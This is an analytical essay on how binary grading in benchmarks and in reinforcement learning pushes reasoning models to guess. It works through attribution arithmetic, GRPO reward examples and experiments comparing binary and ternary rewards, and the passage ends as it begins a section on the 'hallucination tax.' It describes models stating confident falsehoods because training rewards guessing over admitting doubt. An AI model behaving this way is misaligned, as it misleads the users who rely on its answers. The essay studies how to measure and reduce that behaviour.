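# How much of reasoning-model hallucination do grading incentives explain?

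## What needs explaining, and what would it mean to explain "how much"?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a passage or answer a question. A hallucination is a false statement that such a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in the autumn. The model could have replied "I don't know", which would have been an abstention, meaning a reply that declines to answer because the model is unsure.

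A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. The steps help with many tasks. Kalai and colleagues note, for example, that DeepSeek-V3 could not count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. But several reports in 2025 suggested that reasoning models hallucinate more. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reported that o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% on PersonQA, a test of facts about people, against 16% for its predecessor o1, and left the cause open. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies with similar results, though *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute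 over whether the pattern holds for models that have gone through the full sequence of training.

### The stages of training

That sequence usually has four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which is where it learns most of the facts it can later produce. The text doesn't label statements as true or false. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, which for a reasoning model include long worked solutions. In preference training, people or another model compare responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

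The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, such as one in mathematics, and a simple program compares each final answer with the known solution. Training then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt relative to others at the same problem. Wang and colleagues describe the reward at this stage as "usually binary". A binary reward gives one value to a correct answer and a lower one to everything else, including abstention.

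Developers vary the order and mix of these stages. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced badly structured text that switched between languages, and that a round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand fixed this. According to Hu and colleagues, the combination has since become the dominant approach. Hallucinations are hard to trace to a source because each stage could affect how often a model abstains. For example, fine-tuning examples might contain an answer to every question, and the people who compare responses might prefer confident ones. A released model carries the effects of all four stages, and we cannot separate them from its error count alone.

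### Error rate and guess rate

On a question with a single right answer, a reply is right, wrong or an abstention. Two different measures follow from this count:

- error rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions
- guess rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions)

The error rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. The guess rate is the share of questions it answers wrongly instead of abstaining, counting only those it does not get right.

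The literature uses "hallucination rate" for both the error rate and the guess rate. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's post accompanying the paper by Kalai and colleagues, uses "rate of hallucination" for the error rate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions from the firm Artificial Analysis, uses the term for what is essentially the guess rate: wrong answers as a share of all replies that were not fully correct, including partly correct ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use in late 2026, keeps that definition. The two rates can differ widely. On the original benchmark, GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting had a "hallucination rate" of 81%, but it answered 39% of the questions correctly, so its wrong answers came to about 49% of all questions.

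The table shows both measures for some OpenAI models. SimpleQA has about four thousand short factual questions. The system card does not specify the denominator of the PersonQA hallucination rate. The table treats the rate as a share of all questions, which fits the published figures, and counts the remainder as abstentions.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong (error rate) | Abstained | Guess rate |
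|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| o1, PersonQA | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| o3, PersonQA | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| o4-mini, PersonQA | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |

On PersonQA, o4-mini has a much higher error rate than o3 but a slightly lower guess rate. It makes more errors mainly because it knows fewer of the answers. OpenAI also attributes the errors to smaller models having less knowledge of the world. By contrast, o3 answered more questions correctly than o1, which left fewer it could get wrong, yet it made twice as many errors. A lack of knowledge cannot explain that increase. OpenAI observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both true and false. Something made o3 answer where o1 would have abstained, but the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to identify the cause.

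### Four candidate causes

According to the grading-incentive account, models guess because training and tests give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer. A knowledge gap is a fact that the model cannot produce because pretraining did not teach it. Poor self-knowledge means that the model cannot tell which questions it will get right, so it has no good basis for abstaining. Compounding error occurs when later steps in a chain of reasoning rely on an early mistake, which can make the answer wrong even when the model has all the facts it needs.

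Hallucinations can't be divided neatly into percentages by cause, because more than one cause can contribute to the same hallucination. Kalai and colleagues combine two causes in their account, where pretraining leaves gaps in the model's knowledge and grading then discourages answers that acknowledge them.

### Why the shares do not add up to 100%

A wrong answer like the birthday one occurs only when the model lacks the right answer and answers anyway.

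Suppose a model faces 100 questions, lacks the answer to 40, and guesses on 90% of those 40. Suppose also that every guess is wrong, which is nearly true of birthdays, where a blind guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The model then makes 40 × 0.9 = 36 errors. Better pretraining that halves the number of answers it lacks would leave 20 × 0.9 = 18 errors. Training that halves its guessing rate instead would leave 40 × 0.45 = 18. Each change alone removes 18 errors, but both together leave 20 × 0.45 = 9 errors and so remove 27, which is less than the sum of the two separate reductions.

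The missing 9 are errors that either measure alone would have removed, so the separate totals count them twice. The measure applied first gets credit for 18 errors and the other for 9, so the credit depends on the order. If the remedies were complete, every error would be counted twice, because closing the whole gap would remove them all and so would ending all guessing. Each cause would then be responsible for 100% of the errors, for a total of 200%.

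Epidemiologists have long known that the shares of cases attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%, because one case can have several causes. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) illustrates this with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer: 12 cases per 100,000 person-years among people who both smoke and drink, 3 among those who only drink, and 4 among those who only smoke. If the differences are causal, smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases in the first group (75%) and alcohol for 8 (67%). The shares overlap because some of the cases needed both. The same article describes how critics in the 1970s overlooked this when they rejected a claim that up to 40% of cancer came from occupational exposures, arguing that smoking, diet and alcohol left too small a share. It would be the same mistake to conclude that grading incentives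 can explain at most 10% of hallucinations because knowledge gaps lie behind 90% of them.

Some methods produce shares that sum to exactly 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* presents one, but it assigns the shares to classes of causal mechanism, and a mechanism may combine several causes. In the example, all 36 errors come from a missing answer combined with a guess. That combination would receive the entire 100%, and we would still not know how to divide it between the missing answer and the guess.

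How important a cause appears also depends on what varies in the data. Rothman and Greenland borrow an example from poultry, in which some fowl develop yellow legs only if they have certain genes and also eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will conclude that the trait is genetic, because only one strain develops yellow legs, but a farmer who keeps only that strain and varies the feed will conclude that it comes from diet. Two teams studying hallucination can likewise reach different conclusions and both be right about the models they studied. A team that trains one base model under several rewards holds knowledge nearly constant and will find that rewards matter a great deal, while a team that compares small and large models trained under the same reward will find that knowledge does.

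The model in the example might have a 90% guess rate because training rewarded guessing, or because it lacks the self-knowledge to distinguish the 40 questions it will miss from the 60 it will get right. A high guess rate is therefore not in itself evidence for the grading-incentive account. Trying to reduce the guessing would help separate the two causes. To halve its wrong guesses, a model with good self-knowledge could stop answering 18 of the questions it was getting wrong and keep its right answers, while a model with none would have to answer half as often everywhere and would lose half of its right answers too.

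### Errors added and errors removable

"How much do grading incentives explain?" can mean two easily confused things: how many more errors the model makes than it would have made without the binary reward, or how many errors a better reward would remove.

The answers can differ widely. With the same 40 missing facts and invented guess rates, suppose the model guesses on 75% of them before reinforcement learning and makes 30 errors. If training with a binary reward raises the guess rate to 90%, the model makes 36 errors, so the reward has added 6. If training instead uses a ternary reward, which ranks a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer, and the guess rate falls to 30%, the model makes 12 errors. That is 24 fewer than with the binary reward, or four times the number the binary reward added, because the model was already guessing on most of the facts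 before reinforcement learning.

Counting only the errors that later training removes can also badly underestimate how many the binary reward added. A model might guess on 30% of its gaps before reinforcement learning and on 90% afterwards, so that the binary reward adds 24 errors. If a later round of training with a ternary reward lowers the guess rate only to 75%, it removes just 6.

To estimate how many errors a different reward could remove, researchers can compare training runs that start from the same model and differ only in the reward. To estimate how many errors the binary reward added, they also need to test the starting model on the same questions. But the difference between the starting model and the model trained with the binary reward also includes other effects of the extra training, such as longer chains of reasoning.

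How many errors could be removed also depends on exactly what is changed. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, makes this argument about estimates of how many deaths obesity causes. Exercise, liposuction and gene therapy could all reduce obesity but would save different numbers of lives, so the number of deaths that ending obesity would prevent is undefined until someone specifies the method. "Fixing the incentives" could likewise mean using a ternary reward in the last stage of training or, as OpenAI recommends, changing the scoring rules of the public benchmarks on which developers compete. The effect of new scoring rules would be much harder to predict, because they would change models only through what developers decide to do in response, whereas a ternary reward acts on the model directly.

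A count of errors removed also has to come with a count of right answers lost. Otherwise, a model that replies "I don't know" to every question would count as a perfect remedy, because it never hallucinates. Jackson and colleagues subtract wrong answers from right ones in their main score, and acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth among the 36 models they tested.

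### When a remedy works

Even if a ternary reward removed most of the errors while losing few right answers, it would not follow that the binary reward had caused them. Aspirin relieves headaches, for example, but they aren't caused by a lack of aspirin. Doctors call inferring a cause from what treats it *ex juvantibus*, "from that which helps", and this kind of inference has a long history in the debate over depression. *Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant?* argues that the evidence that antidepressants work can be independent of the theory that a serotonin deficit causes the illness. The drugs may help through serotonin whether or not serotonin was the original problem.

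In the same way, a penalty for wrong answers could teach a model to abstain even if its fine-tuning examples had taught it to answer every question. That result would show that rewards can control guessing, but not where the guessing came from.

A successful remedy is still some evidence about the rival explanations. If the new abstentions fall mostly on questions the model used to get wrong, then the model already had some usable self-knowledge or acquired it during the training, so a complete inability to recognise its own gaps is no longer a plausible explanation. A failed remedy is weaker evidence, because the original reward may not have caused the hallucinations, or it may have created a habit that a later reward could not undo.

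## What does the grading-incentive account claim?

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives zero points for both blank and wrong answers. A student who wants the highest mark should answer every question, guessing when necessary. Later training ought to stop models from making up plausible answers when they don't know the correct one, but in this account they keep doing it because nearly everyone who grades language models scores them by the same rules.

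### Why abstaining never pays under binary grading

The formal argument starts with a set of plausible replies to a question, some of which are abstentions. A grader is binary if it scores every reply 0 or 1, scores all abstentions 0, and scores at least one reply 1. The test-taker knows the possible replies, which of them are abstentions, and that the grader is binary, but not which replies score 1. It can hold any beliefs about which ones do, even badly founded ones.

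Observation 1 in the paper is that, under binary grading, an abstention never has the highest expected score, whatever the test-taker believes. In the proof, every binary grader gives a 1 to at least one reply, so the probabilities that the test-taker assigns to each reply earning a 1 must add up to at least 1. The number of plausible replies is finite, so at least one of them has a probability above zero. Abstentions always score 0, so that reply must be an answer, and its expected score is higher than any abstention's.

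A test-taker with no idea of someone's birthday scores an average of 1/365, or about 0.003 points, by guessing a date and 0 by answering "I don't know."

Kalai and colleagues call the proof trivial, and it needs very few assumptions. It holds however much a model knows and whether or not it can search the web, because a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing. But it assumes that some reply other than an abstention is correct. The Bias Benchmark for QA, a test of social prejudice, contains many questions that break this assumption. One describes a Christian and a Muslim both running from the scene of a bombing and asks who likely planted the bomb. The answer key lists "I don't know" as correct, so guessing has no advantage.

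Observation 1 also identifies the best reply without specifying how much better it is. Guessing a birthday gains 0.003 points on average, while guessing between two equally likely options gains half a point. A test-taker who maximized their expected score would guess in both cases. But training only approximately maximizes a model's score, so it might reinforce guessing between the two options without reinforcing guessing a birthday.

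### The survey of ten benchmarks

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined four prominent leaderboards, covering ten benchmarks in total, to find out how common binary grading is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing benchmarks, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on their own benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions | Multiple-choice accuracy |
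| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many subjects | Multiple-choice accuracy |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | Multiple-choice accuracy |
| BBH | 23 hard tasks from a larger collection | Multiple-choice or exact match |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with the known answer |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with the known answer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions from dozens of fields | Multiple-choice or match with the known answer |
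| SWE-bench | 2,294 software problems | Whether the repaired code passes tests |
| IFEval | Writing to detailed instructions | Whether the text follows each instruction |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | Rating from 1 to 10 by a language model |

All the benchmarks except WildBench use binary grading and give no credit for abstaining. WildBench may not favour abstention either. Its instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so "I don't know" could score lower than an invented answer. Several of the other benchmarks use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept long wrong answers, which further rewards bluffing.

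Ten benchmarks, chosen for their prominence, are a small sample. HELM has hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know". But developers pay attention to the ten. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. A more serious limitation is that some of the ten have little to do with hallucination. A model has little reason to abstain on one IFEval task, which is to summarise a Wikipedia page in at least 300 words without using a comma.

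The survey also covers only the tests people use to compare finished models, not the rewards developers use to train them.

### How large a penalty makes abstaining worthwhile?

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect this score from answering:

- expected score = p − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). That fraction is the confidence threshold, t. Solving for the penalty gives:

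- L = t ÷ (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 and 90% needs 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, which is the same as binary grading. The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but this is an error, since a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at 67%. The revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives 3.

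A grader can produce the same choices without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a model gains by answering only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. The *Nature* version mostly uses this scheme because it is easier to explain.

Some exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and formerly the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues would add a stated confidence threshold to each question. The instructions might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, and would also give the penalty for a mistake. They call these thresholds explicit confidence targets. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model will score better under some penalties and a bold one under others. If the penalty is stated, one model could do best under all of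 them, because it can guess when mistakes aren't penalized and abstain when the penalty is high.

A single fixed penalty is also wrong for many uses. Horokh and Rizzo's notes on a lecture by Kalai, *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (2026), discuss a "net score" that Anthropic used in 2026, with +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Under this score, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever its confidence is above 50%. That threshold may be fine for the meaning of an obscure acronym but is reckless for the number of people a lift can carry.

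Kalai and colleagues want to add confidence targets to the main benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, instead of creating more hallucination tests. A developer who improves a model's score on one hallucination test by making it abstain will lose points on all the benchmarks that reward guessing.

### Two routes from grading to behaviour

Grading could make models guess through training or through selection. In training, a binary reward could directly change how often a model abstains. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the work by Kalai and colleagues, described this route in a talk about it, saying that post-training penalises "I don't know" as heavily as errors. In selection, developers compare candidate models or training methods and keep whichever score best on the benchmarks. The models never need to train on those benchmarks.

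In OpenAI's post about the paper, Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but that scoreboards based on accuracy motivate developers to build models that guess. In the *Nature* version, they add that benchmark scores influence the choice of data, architectures and algorithms.

Either route could exist without the other. A company that ignored every leaderboard might still train with a binary reward because a program that checks answers is easy to write. Another company might train a cautious model with a ternary reward, then decide not to release it because a rival's model is two points more accurate.

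The survey of benchmarks is evidence about selection. Evidence for the training route has to come from the rewards used in training, which Wang and colleagues describe as usually binary. Selection is harder to study because it depends on decisions inside companies. Benchmark pressure does not always determine those decisions. For example, OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini.

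In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues added an experiment that bears on selection. They tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations by giving the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The method kept the first answer if they did and replaced it with an abstention if they didn't.

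This reduced all four models' errors but also lowered their accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. When wrong answers were penalised by 1 point, the method raised all four models' scores, with Grok 4's rising from 0.02 to 0.21 points per question. A developer would therefore reject the method if they looked only at accuracy but adopt it if they looked at the penalised score. The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show that developers follow it.

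The team then repeated the test with the scoring rules stated in each question. The method now improved the average score at every penalty, including zero, where Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.71 to 0.73. But the zero-penalty result has little to do with abstention, because the researchers changed the method in that condition so that the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained.

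### What happens when a model knows the rules

The same paper has a more revealing comparison, between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. The researchers asked both models the SimpleQA questions, first without mentioning scoring, then with a note that only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model | Scoring stated? | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
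| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Adding an instruction to guess nearly eliminated GPT-5-mini's abstentions. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was correct. The same instruction hardly changed o4-mini's behavior, which was already like that of GPT-5-mini when told to guess.

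Kalai and colleagues describe language models as "always in exam mode". That fits o4-mini well, but not GPT-5-mini. Comparing the two models can't show why they differ, but it does show that a lack of knowledge was not the main reason, since they got almost the same number of questions right when both guessed.

Telling a model about a penalty works less well than telling it to guess. The four larger models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four averaged below zero without the consistency check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Stating an incentive in the prompt is therefore not enough to produce the best behaviour under that incentive, at least in models already trained in other ways. Since the experiment changed only prompts and scoring, it can't show what a different reward during training would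 do.

### How reinforcement learning uses the reward

Observation 1 is about the best possible reply, but a training method has only a handful of attempts to learn from. GRPO turns the rewards for a group of attempts at the same question into an "advantage" for each one:

- advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

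In a group of four attempts with one right answer, one wrong answer and two abstentions, a binary reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else has an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.87. The right answer's advantage is 1.5 ÷ 0.87, or about 1.73, and each of the other three has an advantage of about −0.58. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same results, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Under a ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41 for the right answer, −1.41 for the wrong one and 0 for the abstentions.

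If the group instead consists of two wrong answers and two abstentions, the binary reward is −1 for all four, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Under the ternary reward, the average is −0.5, which gives the abstentions an advantage of +1 and the wrong answers −1.

| Group of four attempts | Reward | Right answer | Each wrong answer | Each abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
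| 1 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | Binary | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | Ternary | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| 2 wrong, 2 abstentions | Binary | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2 wrong, 2 abstentions | Ternary | none | −1 | +1 |

The binary reward thus directly reduces abstention only on questions that the model sometimes gets right. Even there, it discourages wrong answers exactly as much as abstentions and makes the right answer more likely, so this direct effect doesn't by itself produce hallucinations. On questions that the model never gets right, any loss of abstention has to come from generalization. Training on solvable questions changes the same network that handles unsolvable ones, so a model that learns always to answer in mathematics might also start answering questions about obscure people. The reward arithmetic doesn't determine how far this habit spreads.

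Lucky guesses complicate this. If a model makes 16 random guesses at a birthday, the chance that one is right is only about 4%. A lucky guess then gets a very large advantage of 3.87, and the others get −0.26 each. With four-option multiple-choice questions, 16 random guesses will include at least one right answer 99% of the time. An abstention in the group would then almost always get a negative advantage, even if the model knew nothing about the subject. The format of the training questions could therefore matter a great deal.

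With the ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1, an abstention has a positive advantage when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, and a negative advantage when it contains more right ones. This is the 50% threshold from the penalty formula. With a penalty of 3, an abstention would have a negative advantage only if right answers outnumbered wrong ones by more than three to one.

The binary and ternary rewards can directly reinforce or discourage only replies the model produces. If a group contains one right answer, three wrong ones and no abstentions, the two rewards produce identical advantages. If the model never abstains at the start of training, the ternary reward has no abstentions to reinforce.

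These examples simplify real training. Some versions of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs. Many include a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, which could preserve its earlier tendency to abstain or guess.

### What the account predicts

If the training route matters, training runs that start from the same model and differ only in the reward should produce different guess rates, with the highest under the binary reward. Larger penalties should lead to more abstention. If the model has some self-knowledge, most of the added abstentions should be on questions it would have got wrong.

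The GRPO arithmetic allows more specific predictions than Kalai and colleagues make. Under a binary reward, abstention should disappear first on questions the model sometimes solves, and later, if at all, on those it never solves. Adding unsolvable problems to the training set should have almost no direct effect under a binary reward, but should increase abstention under a ternary reward as long as the model sometimes abstains. Multiple-choice training questions should encourage guessing more than open-ended ones.

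Selection should instead lead developers who compete on accuracy to release models that guess more than those from developers who track a score that penalises errors. Models should also become more cautious after the main leaderboards start to penalise errors. Both patterns would be hard to interpret because developers differ in many other ways and often change their methods.

The clearest evidence against the training route would be if binary and ternary rewards produced the same guess rate, even though the starting model abstained often enough for the rewards to change its behavior. A starting model that already guessed at nearly everything would also count against it, because the binary reward could then add few errors.

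### What it leaves open

Vempala called the 2025 work "entirely theoretical", and it doesn't estimate how many hallucinations grading causes. It also names several other sources of error. Besides facts that are rare in the training text, these include falsehoods copied from that text, unfamiliar kinds of question, problems that are too hard to compute, such as decrypting a message without the key, and poor internal representations. For example, language models have trouble counting letters because they process text in chunks that are usually longer than a letter. Grading can't explain why a model miscounts the Ds in a word, though it might explain why the model states the wrong count instead of admitting doubt.

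A different view is that some hallucination is unavoidable whatever the incentives. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, treat grading as one of four sources of hallucination, along with faults in the training data, a trade-off between creativity and accuracy, and mathematical limits on what any program can compute. One of their proofs numbers all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to each question as something other than the output of the model with the same number. Every model must therefore get at least one question wrong.

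The proof shows that no model can answer every question correctly. It counts "I don't know" as a failure, just as a binary grader does, but a model that gives this reply to a question it can't answer correctly has said nothing false, so it has not hallucinated. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program could answer questions using a database of known answers and a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would be far less useful than a language model, but it would never hallucinate. The limits that Mohsin and colleagues describe are limits on accuracy, and they don't determine how often a model should guess when it reaches them.

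The account also needs something extra to explain why reasoning models in particular might hallucinate more. Binary benchmarks are older than reasoning models and put pressure on developers of all language models. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers took on a large role with reasoning models, so the training route is the more natural explanation for an increase. But o1 and o3 are both reasoning models, so the training route can explain the gap between them only if they differed in the amount of this training, the questions used, or the reward.

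## What happens when only the reward is changed?

The most direct evidence comes from reward arms, which are training runs that start from the same model and differ only in the reward. If the model from one arm guesses more than the model from another, the cause is either the reward or chance.

### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, both already trained to follow instructions. They trained two copies of each with GRPO, one with a binary reward of +1 or −1 and the other with a ternary reward of +1, 0 or −1. The training questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. They prompted the models to reason step by step and to answer "I don't know" if uncertain.

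Wei and colleagues tested the models on CRAG and on three benchmarks they had not used for training. Most NaturalQuestions questions need a single fact, while HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions require the model to combine several. The table shows averages over all four benchmarks when the models answered from memory. The paper reports right and wrong answers, and the remainder are abstentions.

| Model | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Guess rate |
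|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (starting model) | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Binary | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ternary | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (starting model) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Binary | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ternary | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 30% |

The binary reward nearly eliminated abstention and raised the error rate by 9 percentage points for Qwen and 10 for Llama. The increase could not have been much larger, because the starting models already guessed on nearly four-fifths of the questions they failed to answer correctly and abstained on only about 15% of all questions. Models trained with the ternary reward had lower error rates than those trained with the binary reward, by 58 points for Qwen and 43 for Llama.

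The share of errors that grading explains therefore depends heavily on which meaning of "explain" is used, even for the same models. Errors added during training amount to 13% of the binary-trained Qwen's errors and 16% of the binary-trained Llama's. A ternary reward would have avoided 82% of Qwen's errors and 68% of Llama's.

The lower figures cover only this last round of training. Both models had already learned to guess most of the time at some earlier stage, and training without rewards can also produce guessing. When the team instead fine-tuned the starting models to imitate the reference answers, they also stopped abstaining, and the error rate rose to 79% for Qwen and 75% for Llama, higher than under the binary reward.

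Under the ternary reward, Qwen's share of correct answers was 10 percentage points lower than under the binary reward and 4 points lower than before training. For Llama, the drops were 6 points and 1 point. But both models were better than chance at selecting which questions to answer. The ternary-trained Qwen answered 31.5% of the questions, getting 19% of all questions right and 13% wrong. If the binary-trained version had answered the same number, chosen at random, it would have got about 9% right and 22% wrong. Llama got 31% right, compared with 19% under random selection.

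Even so, the scores are modest. If each wrong answer cancels out a right one and abstaining scores zero, the ternary-trained models averaged 5.7 points for Qwen and 10.5 for Llama. Both scored below zero on MuSiQue, so they still answered too often to maximize their own reward.

### When a binary reward removes errors

Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison with retrieval, giving the models web pages or Wikipedia passages that might contain the answer. The ternary reward again produced the lowest error rates, 14.6% for Qwen and 18.8% for Llama. But this time the binary reward reduced Llama's error rate, from 54.1% to 47.7%, even though the model's guess rate rose from 87% to almost 100%.

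When a model stops abstaining on a question, its answer is either right or wrong, so the change in errors equals the drop in abstentions minus the gain in right answers. When Llama had documents to read, its abstention rate could fall by only 8 points, and training helped it find many more right answers.

In a separate experiment, reported in *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models on 19,200 examples from NaturalQuestions and tested them without documents on other questions from that benchmark. The same arithmetic applies to their results. The table shows what the binary reward changed in each experiment, in percentage points.

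| Experiment | Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, from memory | Qwen | −15.1 | +5.9 | +9.2 |
| Wei and colleagues, from memory | Llama | −14.8 | +4.6 | +10.2 |
| Wei and colleagues, with documents | Qwen | −12.9 | +9.3 | +3.6 |
| Wei and colleagues, with documents | Llama | −8.1 | +14.5 | −6.4 |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen | −32.5 | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama | −6.0 | +17.6 | −11.6 |

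In all six rows, the binary reward cut abstention to 2% or less. Errors changed by anything from a rise of 18.5 points to a fall of 11.6 points, depending on how often the model abstained at the start and how much it learned. A rise of "about 10 points" is therefore specific to one set of models and questions.

The result also depends heavily on the training questions. Both teams tested Llama on NaturalQuestions without documents. Its error rate rose by 3 points after training on CRAG but fell by 12 points after training on NaturalQuestions itself. A developer who looked only at the error rate in the second case would conclude that the binary reward had reduced hallucination, and would miss that the model had lost the ability to abstain.

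That loss extends well beyond the training questions. After Gao and colleagues trained Qwen with the binary reward, its abstention rate fell from 22% to zero on biomedical questions and from 6% to 0.1% on hard reasoning tasks. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, on CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the binary-trained Llama was wrong nearly every time, while the ternary-trained version abstained on 84.5%. A binary reward doesn't directly discourage abstention on such questions, so the tendency to answer probably generalized from easier ones.

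The ternary reward also had different effects in the two experiments. In Gao and colleagues' version, it cut Qwen's errors to 5% of questions, but the model abstained on 83% and got only 12% right, about half as many as before training.

### Chance, graders and size

Differences of 40 or 50 points are too large to be luck, but the smaller ones are less certain. Training is expensive, and teams often run each arm only once. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which uses TruthRL's training set and takes its ternary reward as a baseline, reports a single run with one fixed random seed. It gives the size of that training set as only 656 questions. Wei and colleagues always took each model's most likely reply during testing, which makes a test repeatable but doesn't show how much the results would differ after a second training run.

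Another language model graded most of the answers. Wei and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B, and when they tried two other graders on CRAG, the ternary-trained Llama's error rate stayed between 18% and 20%. The published grading prompt covers only whether an answer matches the reference, so abstentions have to be identified in a separate step. Pan and colleagues used a much smaller grader both to check answers and to identify abstentions. In an earlier check, it had agreed with human annotators 82% of the time.

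A right answer can also be a guess. In one example from Wei and colleagues, the question is how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The model found no mention of a win in its documents, concluded that the number was zero, and received full credit.

Most of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, which makes them far smaller than leading models. But Wei and colleagues applied the ternary reward to Llama-3.3-70B, where the average error rate fell from 28.6% to 21.0% while the share of right answers stayed at about 51%. The larger model made fewer errors to begin with, and the reward removed a smaller proportion of them. That test didn't include a binary reward, so it can't show how many errors one would have added.

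### The "hallucination tax"

Reasoning models are trained heavily on mathematics and not usually on factual questions. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems with a binary reward. They used proximal policy optimization, an older reinforcement-learning method than GRPO.

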